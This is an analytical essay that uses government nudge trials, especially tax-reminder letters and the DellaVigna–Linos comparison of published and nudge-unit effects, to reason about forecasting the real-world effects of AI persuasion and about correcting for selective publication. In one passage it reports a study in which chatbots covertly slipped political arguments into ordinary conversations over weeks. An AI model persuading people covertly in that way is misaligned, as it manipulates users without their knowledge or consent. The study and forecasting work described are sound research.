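# What government nudge trials imply for forecasting the effects of AI persuasion

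## Nudges, AI persuasion and how their effects are measured

Forecasting the effects of AI persuasion means estimating how much of an experimental effect will remain in a wider population. In a typical experiment, a person gives an opinion on a political question, talks with a chatbot instructed to change it, and then answers the question again. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports such experiments with almost 77,000 British adults and 19 language models, the systems behind chatbots. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved average agreement by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale. Outside a study, however, people are not paid to have the conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) describes persuasion as two steps, in which a voter first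 receives a message and then accepts it. Most AI experiments measure only whether people accept the message.

Academic researchers reported large effects from small changes to letters, emails and forms, which economists call nudges. Governments then tested similar changes on their own populations under controlled conditions and kept the results. Nudges therefore give forecasters of AI persuasion a related case in which they can compare early published effects with later government results.

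### Nudges and nudge units

The usual definition of a nudge comes from a 2008 book by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A nudge changes the "choice architecture", the way options are presented, so that behaviour shifts predictably while every option stays open and financial incentives stay much the same. This excludes fines, subsidies and bans. Thaler and Sunstein also required a nudge to be "easy and cheap to avoid". *META BI*, a scheme for classifying behavioural interventions, adopts their wording but notes that researchers have not reached a final consensus on a definition. Most nudges used by governments are simple, such as a shorter letter, a reminder, a prompt to plan when to act, or a sentence about what other people do.

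For example, in January 2015 the US Defense Department emailed 139,273 service members who, because of a change in the military pay system, had to re-enrol in a retirement savings plan or see their contributions stop. The Office of Evaluation Sciences, a federal team that tests such communications, helped to rewrite the department's standard email. The new version presented the New Year as a fresh start, set out the three steps for re-enrolling and warned readers that they could lose the chance to save. Service members whose Social Security numbers ended in 00 to 49 got the old email and the rest got the new one. The plan was the same for everyone. A week later, 23.5% of the first group had re-enrolled, against 28.7% of the second. In *One email enables 22% more Servicemembers to re-enroll*, the Office of Evaluation Sciences acknowledges that some of the extra people may only have re-enrolled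 sooner than they otherwise would have, which a one-week outcome cannot rule out.

A nudge unit is a team in government, or working for governments, that designs and tests nudges. David Cameron and Nick Clegg set up the seven-person Behavioural Insights Team in Downing Street after the 2010 election. In *Finding the 'unicorns'*, Halpern (2019), then its chief executive, calls it the first such team in any government. In 2014 it became a company partly owned by the Cabinet Office, and according to the Behavioural Insights Team, the charity Nesta has owned all of it since December 2021. By then, according to Nesta, the team had run more than 700 randomised trials.

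The Obama administration launched the Office of Evaluation Sciences in 2015, with an executive order telling federal agencies to apply behavioural science and, where possible, to test the results rigorously. The Behavioural Insights Team opened a North American office the same year and went on to work with more than 50 US cities. These two organisations matter most here because the economists DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the results of every trial that either had run. The federal office is still recruiting evaluators, and its advertisement, *Apply for an OES Evaluation Fellowship!* (2026), lists an evaluation of generative AI chat tools among the office's projects.

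Researchers describe what these units do as nudging "at scale", meaning that an administration runs the nudge on its real population through its normal channels, usually with many thousands of people in each group. DellaVigna and Linos point out that a nudge at scale is also one that an agency found politically, socially and financially feasible. Staff at the two units rated their final designs as further from what they had wanted than academic researchers rated theirs, so a smaller effect at scale can partly reflect a more cautious nudge.

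### AI persuasion, by message and by conversation

Burtell and Woodside (2023) define AI persuasion as "a process by which AI systems ...". *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) quotes this definition but uses a broader one that covers behaviour and preferences as well as beliefs, and includes both honest argument and manipulation. The broader definition better suits a comparison with nudges, since nudge trials measure what people do. AI experiments have begun to measure behaviour too. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports effects of over ten percentage points on signing a real petition.

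An AI can try to persuade people with a single message or in a conversation. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest that conversation may be more persuasive because the system can adjust its approach to each reply and, over a long exchange, move a person by steps too small to notice. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the difference by giving some participants a 200-word AI-written message instead of a chat. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and were more persuasive than the message, by 41% (2.9 points) with one model and 52% (3.6 points) with another.

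Those figures also imply that the static message alone moved opinion by about 7 points, so most of the effect required only that people agree to take part and read the text. Chen and colleagues found that conversation had no advantage over a well-chosen three-minute video of a teacher arguing the same case. The added effect of conversation therefore seems to depend a good deal on what it is compared with.

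### How to read an effect

Suppose an administration wants more people to enrol in a public programme. It splits its mailing list at random, sends the old letter to 10,000 people and a rewritten one to 10,000 others. Of the first group 17.2% enrol, and of the second 18.6%. The numbers are close to the average nudge-unit trial as the working paper by DellaVigna and Linos (2020) reports it. (The published version has 17.3% for the control groups and counts 241 nudges where the working paper counted 243.)

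This is a randomised trial. Chance alone decides who gets which letter, so the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, and any difference in enrolment larger than chance would produce comes from the letter. The people with the old letter are the control group. A trial measures the effect of a nudge relative to what the control group receives, so the service-member trial measured the benefit of rewriting an email, not of sending one. For about 61% of the nudges that DellaVigna and Linos collected, the control group got no message within the trial. Perhaps surprisingly, the average effect was similar either way, at 1.42 points for those nudges and 1.34 for the rest.

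In the example, take-up, the share of people who do what the message asks, rose by 1.4 percentage points from 17.2%, a relative increase of about 8%. In a group of 1,000 people, about 172 would enrol with the old letter, another 14 enrol because of the new one, and 814 still do not. The relative figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate. Fourteen extra people per thousand would be a 70% increase if take-up started at 2%, and a 2% increase if it started at 70%. In the service-member trial, the headline "22% more" and the 5.2-point difference describe the same result.

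That trial is a poor guide to the typical nudge because its effect is nearly four times the average. A few successes also raise the average a lot, and half of the nudges increased take-up by about half a percentage point or less.

The measured difference of 1.4 points partly reflects chance, because another random split of the same list would have given a slightly different answer. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary from split to split. In the example it is √(0.172 × 0.828 / 10,000 + 0.186 × 0.814 / 10,000), or about 0.54 points. The 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 0.3 to 2.5 points. Researchers call a result statistically significant if a difference at least as large as the one measured would occur less than 5% of the time when the treatment did nothing. In the example that probability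 is about 1%, so the result is significant. Statistical significance does not show whether an effect is big enough to matter.

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a trial of a given size would find significant 80% of the time. It is about 2.8 standard errors. The 80% is a convention, used in 240 of the 267 registered economics trials whose power calculations DellaVigna and Linos gathered. With the two enrolment rates fixed, the minimum detectable effect varies with group size as follows, in percentage points.

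| People in each group | Standard error | 95% interval around 1.4 | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.4 | −3.4 to 6.2 | about 7 |
| 10,000 | 0.54 | 0.3 to 2.5 | about 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.17 | 1.1 to 1.7 | about 0.5 |

The first two rows are realistic, since the median nudge in academic journals had 484 people in its treatment group and the median nudge-unit one had 10,006. With 500 people per group, a trial would find a true effect of 1.4 points statistically significant less than 10% of the time. When it did, it would greatly overestimate the effect, because a measured difference must be nearly 5 points to be significant at that sample size.

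To measure opinions, researchers usually ask for agreement on a scale, from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100, and report how far the average moved. To compare different scales, they divide that movement by the standard deviation, the typical spread of people's answers. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), some participants talked once with a chatbot that argued openly against their view of universal basic income. Attitudes moved by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale. When the researchers treated one of their questions as a yes-or-no ballot, the same conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. All three figures are correct, but they give very different impressions of the effect's size. For the enrolment letter, where the outcome is yes or no, 1.4 percentage points is about 0.04 standard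 deviations.

The term "percentage points" can mislead. In a nudge trial, it refers to the change in the share of people who do something. Hackenburg and colleagues use it for points of average agreement on a 0-to-100 scale, where a 10-point effect could mean that everyone became slightly more favourable and nobody changed sides. A forecaster therefore cannot divide their 12 points by the nudge units' 1.4 to find how many times stronger a chatbot's effect is than a letter's.

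The last measure, the intention-to-treat effect, is the average effect on everyone assigned to a treatment, including those it never reached. The 1.4 points in the example is an intention-to-treat effect, because the 10,000 people include those who threw the new letter away unopened. If only half of the 10,000 read the letter, and it had no effect on the rest, the effect on readers was 2.8 points. Velez and colleagues made the same calculation for a different group in their experiment, whose chatbot slipped arguments about basic income into ordinary conversations over eight weeks. Assignment to that chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and raised the share of people who encountered at least one such argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the first effect by the second gives an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on the people the arguments reached, assuming the chatbot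 had no effect on anyone else.

In a survey experiment on AI persuasion, nearly everyone assigned to a conversation with the AI has it, so the intention-to-treat effect is close to the effect on people reached. To predict the effect on a population, a forecaster still has to multiply that figure by the share of people who would ever have such a conversation. A nudge-unit result needs no such adjustment, at least for a similar mailing to similar people, because it already includes people who didn't read the letter.

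### What nudge trials offer an AI forecaster

From 2015 to July 2019, the two American units ran 165 trials on almost 37 million people and wrote a report on each, whatever the result. Academic papers cover only 13% of these trials. DellaVigna and Linos kept the 126 that had random assignment, a clear control group and a yes-or-no outcome. They excluded trials that involved money or changed a default (what happens to people who do nothing, such as automatic enrolment in a pension). They applied similar restrictions to 102 trials from two reviews of the academic literature, which left 26. The average effect was 8.7 percentage points in the academic trials and 1.4 in the units' trials.

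Very few fields allow that comparison, because usually nobody has a full list of the unpublished experiments. DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to predict the average effect in the nudge-unit trials. The median academic researcher predicted 4.0 percentage points, almost three times the true figure, while the median nudge practitioner predicted 1.95. The most likely explanation is that the academics extrapolated from the published papers they knew, as does anyone who forecasts AI persuasion from published experiments.

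Nudge trials alone cannot settle how AI persuasion will affect people, because people cannot raise objections with a letter as they can in a conversation. The trials also measure actions, such as paying a bill or getting a vaccine, rather than opinions.

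## Choosing a starting estimate: what tax letters achieved

Forecasters often begin with a set of similar past cases, called a reference class, and use the average result as a starting estimate. Tax letters are a convenient reference class for written persuasion because a tax authority knows who owes money, can send different letters to random groups, and can see in its own records who pays.

The effects in these trials range from about one to nearly 40 percentage points. They vary partly because the taxpayers differ, and partly because some researchers compared a new letter with no letter, while others compared it with the letter the authority already sent.

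### The British trials

Most people in Britain pay income tax through their employer, but around ten million, including many self-employed people, file a return and pay the tax authority directly. *The Behavioralist As Tax Collector* (Hallsworth, List and colleagues, 2017) reports two trials with more than 200,000 of these filers who had declared their income but missed the 31 July payment deadline.

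The tax authority's policy was to write to all late payers, so everyone in the trials received a reminder. In August 2011, 101,471 people got either the standard letter, which gave the size of the debt and the ways to pay, or one of five versions with a sentence or two added near the top. Three versions described what most taxpayers do, which psychologists call a social norm message. The other two mentioned public services. The longest letter had 133 words, compared with 104 in the standard one. A year later, the researchers tested 13 additions, this time in bold type, on another 119,527 people.

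The main outcome was whether someone paid at least part of the debt within 23 days, the last point before the next reminder could arrive. In the table, each payment rate is the standard letter's rate plus the estimated gain in percentage points.

| Added message | Paid within 23 days | Gain at 23 days | Gain at 70 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2011:** none (standard letter) | 35.8% | – | – |
| Nine in ten people pay on time | 37.1% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
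| Nine in ten people in the UK pay on time | 37.9% | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Same, plus "you are in the small minority" | 39.6% | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Paying tax means we all gain public services | 37.4% | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Not paying means we all lose them | 37.4% | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| **2012:** none (standard letter) | 33.6% | – | – |
| Most people in the UK pay on time | 35.0% | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Most people in your area pay on time | 35.8% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
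| Most people with a debt like yours have paid | 36.6% | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Your area and debts like yours, combined | 38.6% | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| You are in the small minority | 38.3% | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Nine in ten pay, and you are in the minority | 37.8% | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Everyone should pay on time | 35.8% | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Most people agree that everyone should | 34.2% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Nine in ten agree that everyone should | 35.3% | 1.7 | 1.8 |
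| 88% agree that everyone should | 37.0% | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Nine in ten agree, and nine in ten pay | 37.2% | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| How to pay, and whom to call | 36.8% | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| We are charging you interest | 37.5% | 3.9 | 0.6 |

The standard errors at 23 days are about 0.5 points for 2011 and 0.8 for 2012, so the smallest gains could be chance.

Telling people that they were in a small minority worked in both years. For 2011, Hallsworth and colleagues highlight a gain of 5.1 points, estimated with a model that adjusts for age, sex and size of debt. Adjusting should matter little when letters are assigned at random, and it barely changed the estimates for the other four messages. The researchers used the unadjusted 3.8 points to calculate revenue, and the 2012 repeat gave 4.2, so about 4 points is the safer figure.

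Norms about a narrower group also tended to do better, and combining the local area with similar debts gave the largest gain. Messages about what people do beat messages about what people think by 1.4 points on average. "88% of people agree" gained twice as much as "nine out of ten people agree". Hallsworth and colleagues suggest that a precise number may seem more credible, but with 13 messages, a gap like this could easily be luck. Luck also makes the best message in a trial a poor starting estimate. On average, the five messages of 2011 gained 2.2 points and the 13 messages of 2012 gained 2.9.

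The gains also depended on who got the letter. In 2012 the combined norm and minority message raised payment by 7.4 points among people who had paid on time in the previous two years, and by a statistically insignificant 1.4 points among those who had recently been late.

Much of the gain was earlier payment. By day 70, 80.1% of the people who got the standard letter in 2011 had paid, and the minority message's lead had shrunk from 3.8 points to 1.0. In 2012 its lead shrank from 4.2 points to 2.0, and the message brought payment forward by 2.2 days on average. Meanwhile, the tax authority sent more letters to people who still owed money and then telephoned them, so we cannot tell from the trials how long the lead would have lasted without this pressure. Hallsworth and colleagues therefore call the money that the messages brought in within 23 days, £4.9 million in the first trial and £9.3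 million in the second, accelerated revenue. Earlier payment has some value because it saves the cost of chasing debts. But a starting estimate needs to specify when payment is measured, since the same message had a lead of about 4 points after three weeks and only 1 or 2 points after ten.

### The 15-point gain publicised in 2012

A much larger figure for British tax letters was already circulating. It came from the Behavioural Insights Team's *Applying behavioural insights to reduce fraud, error and debt*, an early 2012 report for officials that included preliminary results. *How Behavioral Science Can Improve Tax Policy* (Marron 2012) quotes a newspaper column on the trial by Richard Thaler, who advised the team. The tax authority sent various letters to 140,000 taxpayers, and those that mentioned a norm in the recipient's area raised the share who paid within six weeks by 15 percentage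 points over the old-style letter. The Decision Lab's *How normative messaging increased tax compliance by 15%* reports a payment rate of 83.0% for letters that named the recipient's town, 15.5 points above the control group.

Hallsworth and colleagues also tested a local norm and measured payment at six weeks. The gain was 1.0 point, small enough that it could be due to chance. The length of the window therefore cannot explain the gap between the two results.

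The results may differ because the earlier trial changed more than one sentence. Marron describes the change as "rewriting the letter", whereas Hallsworth and colleagues kept the rest of the letter the same. The trials probably also covered different debtors, or the same kind of debtors at different stages, because The Decision Lab's figures imply that 67.5% of the earlier control group had paid, against 50.9% of the later one at six weeks. Neither explanation is confirmed. For a forecast about adding a local norm to an existing letter, 1 or 2 points is the better starting estimate, because it comes from a trial that tested the effect of that sentence alone.

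Even in 2012, officials expected the letters mostly to bring in tax earlier rather than raise more of it. Research Live's *The power of early behavioural commitment* quoted an estimate that sending the best letters to everyone would bring in £160 million a year about six weeks sooner and raise £30 million in additional revenue. The additional revenue also depended on tax collectors using the time they saved to pursue other debts.

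### Reminders, simpler letters, norms and threats

A reminder helps people who forgot or put the task off, so its effect depends on how many of them there are. *Nudging Businesses to Pay Their Taxes* (Gillitzer and Sinning, 2018) found that a simple reminder to Australian businesses raised the probability of payment by about 25 percentage points compared with no letter.

An Indonesian trial found a much smaller effect. *Behavioural prompts to increase early filing of tax returns* (Persian, Prastuti and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of 11.2 million people who had registered to file online. It tested emails meant to get people to file at least two weeks before the deadline. One group got no email, another got the kind of email used in earlier years, and five groups got new versions. The most effective version asked people to choose a filing date and offered to remind them of it. It raised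 early filing from 34.9% with no email to 37.0% (95% confidence interval for the increase: 1.97 to 2.17 points), and overall filing from 65.6% to 66.7%. The old email also raised filing, so the new email's advantage over the old one must be smaller than its advantage over no email.

Simplifying a tax letter can raise payment more than adding a sentence to it. In *How to Improve Tax Compliance?*, De Neve, Imbert and colleagues (2020) ran four experiments that together covered all income taxpayers in Belgium. They shortened the tax authority's letters and made the required action easier to find. Among late payers, the simpler reminder raised payment by as much as 23% relative to the standard reminder, or about 10 percentage points at the payment deadline. Among everyone with tax to pay, a simpler bill raised timely payment by only 0.7%.

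Both Belgian results compare a new letter with an existing one, so better wording can have a large effect if the old letter was confusing and the readers have not yet paid. The effect on late payers also faded, as in Britain. The new letter's 10-point lead shrank to 1.0 point by the end of the tax cycle, because bailiffs and other enforcement eventually made nearly everyone pay. De Neve and colleagues estimate that the lead would have been 5.2 points without that enforcement.

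Appeals to social norms and public services have less consistent effects. In Belgium, adding such messages to the simpler letters did not increase compliance and sometimes reduced it. The Irish tax authority, Revenue (2017), pooled 20 trials and found that social norm messages lowered the target behaviour by 1.6%, while simpler and more prominent wording raised it by 3.3% and warnings of penalties raised it by 8.0%.

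In Guatemala, however, a letter citing a social norm did work. The tax authority divided 43,387 people and firms that had not paid their income tax for 2013 into groups that received no letter, the usual letter or one of four new ones. All the letters led more of them to declare their income, but only two led more of them to pay. One told recipients that 64.5% of taxpayers had already paid. The other warned that the authority would now treat a failure to declare as a deliberate choice. *Location Matters* (Dong, Satyadini and Sinning, 2025) summarises the result as a tripling of tax receipts. A tripling may still be a small change in percentage points if few people paid before. But the effect was still there after 12 months, so these letters did more than speed up payment.

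A norm may also work partly as a threat. Hallsworth and colleagues showed some of their letters to 231 people in a Chicago laboratory. The participants found the minority messages more threatening than the plain statement that nine in ten people pay on time, although they did not think punishment was any more likely or severe. In a later field experiment on tax compliance, Floyd, Hallsworth and colleagues found that messages about monitoring and enforcement had the most influence.

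Explicit threats often have the largest effects. *Deterring Property Tax Delinquency in Philadelphia* (Chirico, Inman and colleagues, 2017) compared sending late payers one of seven letters with sending them nothing, and the letters that threatened economic sanctions worked best. None of the letters made people more punctual the following year.

Dong and colleagues tested letters to small businesses in Indonesia in a trial with 12,000 firms. Compared with no letter, a warning of penalties raised the share of firms that filed a return with tax due by nearly 40 percentage points. That is almost 20 times the effect of the best email in the same country, so knowing only the country is of little help to a forecaster. The letters reduced compliance close to tax offices in Jakarta, where most firms already complied.

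The most striking sums come from the Dominican Republic, where a 2018 law had made tax evasion punishable by prison. Holz, List and Zentner sent messages to more than 28,000 self-employed people and 56,000 firms, and the control group got a plain reminder of the deadline. According to UChicago News' *Emails worth $100 million*, messages that mentioned prison raised the tax paid by firms by about 45%, or $52 million. Messages that also implied that the authorities could treat errors as intentional raised it by $103 million, and messages that warned of public disclosure raised it by about $23 million. The top 20% of firms paid over 80% of corporate tax, so fairly few firms could account for much of these increases. The messages also told people about a real and severe new penalty, so they are a poor guide to the effects of messages that rely on argument alone.

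### The pooled result

*Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2025) combines the results of many such trials in a meta-analysis. About a quarter of taxpayers complied without any message. A simple reminder raised that share by 2.7 percentage points. Compared with a reminder alone, appeals to norms, public services or moral duty added 1.4 points, and warnings about audits or penalties added 3.2 points.

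These averages are less precise than they look. In their 2024 working paper, Antinyan and Asatryan derive them from 218 estimates in 44 papers, and the standard errors imply 95% intervals of roughly 0.7 to 4.7 points for reminders, 0.2 to 2.6 for appeals and 1.6 to 4.8 for warnings. When they give more weight to more precise estimates, the averages fall to 1.7 points for reminders, 1.0 for appeals and 2.4 for warnings. They also find signs that researchers are more likely to report positive and significant results, so the true averages are probably even lower.

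The conclusion about appeals has changed. In the first version, based on 41 studies, Antinyan and Asatryan (2019) concluded that messages without a threat were ineffective on average. A forecaster should therefore treat 1.4 points as a small positive effect that might be close to zero.

The type of taxpayer and the delivery method matter about as much as the message's content. Effects were 2.7 points larger in trials with late payers than in trials with taxpayers in general, and about 1.4 points smaller when researchers measured them more than two months after the message. In-person visits had effects 2.6 points larger than letters did, although only 14 of the estimates came from visits.

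### A letter against silence or against another letter

The 2011 British trial lets us compare the minority message with both no letter and the standard letter on the same day. The authority posted the letters over five working days, in an order unrelated to who the recipients were. On 23 August, the first batch had arrived and the last had not. Among people assigned to the minority message, 10.1% of the first batch had paid by then, against 2.4% of the last, so receiving the letter raised the payment rate by nearly 8 percentage points. Among people who had already received the standard letter, 9.2% had paid, only 0.9 points fewer than with the minority message, and that difference could be due to chance.

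The lead over the standard letter grew to 3.8 points by day 23. The lead over sending no letter is unknown for that date, because everyone had received a letter by then.

Suppose a tax authority wants to use the pooled figures to estimate what a new letter would achieve among 100,000 taxpayers like those in the average trial.

| Letter | People who comply | Gain over no letter | Gain over plain reminder |
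|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25,000 | – | – |
| Plain reminder | 27,700 | 2,700 | – |
| Reminder with an appeal | 29,100 | 4,100 | 1,400 |
| Reminder with a warning | 30,900 | 5,900 | 3,200 |

A letter with an appeal should bring in 4,100 more people if the authority currently sends nothing, but 1,400 more if it already sends the same taxpayers a plain reminder. An authority that already sends reminders but uses the 4,100 figure would credit the new wording with 2,700 people whom the plain reminder would have persuaded anyway.

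The nudge-unit trials collected by DellaVigna and Linos seem to contradict this, since their average effect was about the same whether or not the control group got a message. But the trials also differed in other ways, including the nudges and the people, so the similar averages don't show that a reminder does nothing. They are still a reason not to subtract 2.7 points automatically from every result measured against a control group that got no message. Antinyan and Asatryan's 2.7 also comes from comparing different trials, although a separate calculation using only trials whose control groups got no message gives a similar 2.2.

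Anyone forecasting the effects of AI persuasion has to make the same choice. If a political campaign replaces messages written by its staff with messages written by AI, the effect of the AI is the difference between the two. That difference may be small even if either message would persuade many more people than sending nothing. Chen and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found that a chatbot had no advantage over a well-chosen video. But AI also makes persuasion cheaper, so a group that could not afford to contact voters may now contact a million of them, and the effect on those voters should be measured against no message at all.

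Many forecasts will involve both situations. If *r* is the share of AI messages that replace human ones, the average effect per message is

*r* × (effect of AI over human) + (1 − *r*) × (effect of AI over silence).

The tax figures show how much *r* matters, whether or not letters are a fair comparison for conversations. Suppose a new message adds 1.4 points when it replaces an existing one and 4.1 points when the person would otherwise have received nothing. If 70% of the new messages replace old ones, the average effect is 0.7 × 1.4 + 0.3 × 4.1, or about 2.2 points. If only 20% do, it is about 3.6 points. An experiment on how persuasive a model is cannot measure *r*, because *r* depends on how many people campaigns already reach and how many more they would contact if each message cost less.

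## Correcting for selective publication: journals against nudge units

The pooled tax figures come from trials that somebody decided to write up. If researchers write up significant results more often than null ones, and journals accept them more often, this selective publication will make the average published effect larger than the average effect across all trials. DellaVigna and Linos could estimate the size of this bias because they could compare the published trials with the nudge units' complete record.

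### Which trials they compared

Of the 102 academic trials, 100 came from a review by Hummel and Maedche, who searched three databases for papers published since 2008 with "nudge" or "nudging" in the title, abstract or keywords. The table shows how many academic and nudge unit trials each exclusion rule removed.

| | Nudge units | Journals |
|---|---|---|
| Trials at the start | 165 | 102 |
| Not a randomised trial in a real setting | −13 | −50 |
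| No clear control group | −15 | – |
| Financial incentives | −3 | −3 |
| Outcome not yes-or-no | −8 | −21 |
| Only changed a default | 0 | −2 |
| Trials left | 126 | 26 |

Because only yes-or-no outcomes were included, every effect is a difference in percentage points. Excluding defaults removed some strong nudges. DellaVigna and Linos's *Supplement to "RCTs to Scale"* (2022) reports that two default changes in one government trial covered 1.3 million people and raised take-up by 9.4 and 11.2 points. Three defaults in the journal trials had effects of −0.1, 3.9 and 91 points. A default works without the person doing anything, so it is not a good comparison for a letter or an email. Including the defaults would have changed the averages only slightly, to 1.5 points for the units and 9.6 for the journals.

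DellaVigna and Linos added no hand-picked papers, so some well-known trials are missing, including the British tax letters.

| | Journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Nudges | 74 | 241 |
| People | 505,337 | 23.6 million |
| Take-up in control groups | 26.0% | 17.3% |
| Average effect (points) | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| Median effect (points) | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Median people per treatment group | 484 | 10,006 |
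| Median minimum detectable effect (points) | 6.3 | 0.8 |
| Nudges with a significant positive effect | 54% | 48% |
| Nudges with a significant negative effect | 0% | 5% |

The journal trials were much less precise than the nudge units' trials, so they should have missed most small effects. Yet a slightly larger share of their nudges had statistically significant positive effects. DellaVigna and Linos conclude that this is partly because the journal nudges worked much better, but mostly because many academic trials that found no significant effect were never published.

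### How selection inflates an average

Suppose that a nudge truly raises take-up by 1.4 points, from 26% to 27.4%, and that many research teams test it with 484 people in each group. The standard error is √(0.26 × 0.74 / 484 + 0.274 × 0.726 / 484), or 2.84 points. A result is significant only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, or 5.6 points, from zero. Since the true effect is only 1.4 points, a team is unlikely to find a significant increase unless chance greatly inflates its estimate.

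The average of the significant positive results is

true effect + *s* × φ(*a*) / (1 − Φ(*a*)),

where *s* is the standard error, *a* is 1.96 minus the true effect divided by *s*, φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to the left of *a*. In this example *a* is 1.47, the height is 0.136 and the area to the right is 0.071. So about 7% of the teams get a significant positive result, and their average is 1.4 + 2.84 × 1.91, or 6.8 points. That is nearly five times the true effect, even if every team did its work honestly.

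With 10,006 people per group and take-up starting at 17.2%, the standard error is 0.54 points, so a result of 1.1 points is statistically significant. About 73% of trials reach that threshold, and their estimated effects average 1.6 points.

Journals do publish some null results, so the last column of the table shows the published average if they publish every significant positive result and a tenth of the others.

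| True effect | People per group | Significant and positive | Average of those | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 484 | 7% | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 484 | 41% | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 484 | 92% | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| 1.4 | 10,006 | 73% | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Small trials do not bias the average by themselves. If all the trials in the first row were published, they would average 1.4 points. Selection exaggerates the average little in the third row because the true effect is more than three standard errors, so nearly every trial detects it. The exaggeration therefore depends on the size of the true effect relative to the standard error, so a single discount for all published research would be wrong.

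### Estimating the missing trials

DellaVigna and Linos looked first for a link between effect size and imprecision. If selection inflates results, it should inflate those of the least precise trials most. For the journals, the best-fitting line in DellaVigna and Linos's working paper is

effect = 0.1 + 1.05 × minimum detectable effect.

For a trial with the median minimum detectable effect of 6.3 points, the line for the journals predicts an effect of 6.7 points. For a hypothetical trial large enough to detect any effect, however small, it predicts 0.1 points, with a standard error of 1.9. The line for the nudge units is 1.0 + 0.21 × minimum detectable effect, and its slope is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At perfect precision, the predicted effect is therefore no larger for journals than for nudge units.

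This test may overcorrect. Researchers who have reason to expect a large effect may choose a small trial, and trials of in-person nudges tend to have small samples and large effects. Either would produce a slope even without selective publication.

Results close to the significance threshold also suggest selective publication. Many of the papers tested several nudges, and one significant result may be enough to get a paper published, so DellaVigna and Linos took only the most significant nudge from each. They divided its effect by its standard error to get a *t* statistic, which has to reach 1.96 for significance. Nine papers had a *t* statistic between 1.96 and 2.96, and only two had one between 0.96 and 1.96. The government trials showed no such jump. The sample is small, but if both sides of the threshold were equally likely, nine or more of the 11 papers would fall above it only about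 3% of the time. Only three of the 26 papers had no significant nudge, and two of those emphasised a significant result for a subgroup or another outcome.

The full correction is a statistical model with three parts. First, true effects vary between trials, and nudges in the same trial have similar effects. Second, each nudge's measured effect includes a random error, with a spread given by its standard error. Third, a trial with at least one significant nudge is always published, while a trial with none is published with a lower relative probability. DellaVigna and Linos fitted the model by finding the parameter values that made the observed journal results most likely, and estimated this relative probability at 0.10.

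After this correction, the average effect of the journal nudges falls from 8.7 points to 3.9 in the published version and 3.2 in the working paper. The standard error is 1.9 in both, so the 95% interval for the published version runs from about 0.2 to 7.6. The corrected average also depends on the assumed spread of true effects, and is 5.2 points with a single bell curve and 3.2 with three. Weighting each trial roughly by its size, without modeling publication, gives an average of 2.4 points.

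### How much of the gap selection explains

The gap between journals and nudge units is 7.3 points. The published correction lowers the journal average from 8.7 to 3.9 points, so selection accounts for 4.8 points of the gap, or 66%. The share rises to 77% when DellaVigna and Linos let the model account for the type of nudge, and they summarise the two estimates as about 70%. Most of the rest comes from differences in the nudges themselves, such as more contact in person.

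The 2020 working paper stated that selective publication could account for the full difference, based on the slope test. The paper's corrected average of 3.2 points implies that it accounts for about 76% of the difference. The lower published figure is the better one to use, although its standard error of 26 percentage points means that the true share could be much smaller.

They also used the model to simulate the average effect each set of nudges would have shown under different conditions. The figures are in percentage points.

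| | Small trials, selective publication | Large trials, selective publication | Small trials, everything published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal nudges | 7.3 | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| Nudge-unit nudges | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

Publishing every trial would have reduced the journal average far more than running larger trials would. The simulation does not fully reproduce that average, giving 7.3 points instead of 8.7.

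Large trials with selective publication give 2.4 points for the government nudges, but only 1.6 in the worked example above. The example assumed that every nudge has the same true effect. Real effects vary, so a significant result may reflect an unusually effective nudge as well as luck. Some published nudges may therefore work again if repeated. DellaVigna and Linos could not separate the two explanations because the nudge units did not repeat the nudges published in journals.

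The government trials allow a rough check of the correction method. Researchers had written up 16 of the 126 trials as academic papers, and those 16 averaged 0.97 points. When DellaVigna and Linos applied the correction to them alone, they got 0.36 points. But all 126 trials average 1.4, and even those of the federal unit, which ran 11 of the 16, average 1.0, so the correction moved the estimate further from the truth. Sixteen trials are too few to discredit the method, but a forecaster should not assume that correction always brings an average closer to the truth.

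### A few large effects

DellaVigna and Linos found that a single bell curve fits the government results badly because there are some large positive effects but few large negative ones. Two bell curves fit much better. About 78% of trials belong to one centred on 0.35 percentage points (0.34 in the working paper), and the other 22% belong to one centred on 5.1. The average effect is therefore 1.4 points (0.78 × 0.35 + 0.22 × 5.1), and the smaller group accounts for four-fifths of it.

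The two groups describe the spread of effects, but the fit does not show that there are two kinds of nudge. Three groups also fit, with 61% of trials around 0.2 points, 32% around 2.3 and 7% around 8.5. Either way, a forecast of the total effect of a hundred nudges should use the average, while a forecast for one ordinary nudge should be about half a point, with a modest chance of 5 points or more.

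The corrected journal results are even more lopsided. In the model, 86% of trials have effects around 1.3 points and 14% have effects around 19 points, and that 14% accounts for about 70% of the corrected average. With only 26 papers, mistakes in a few of the largest effects could change that average a lot.

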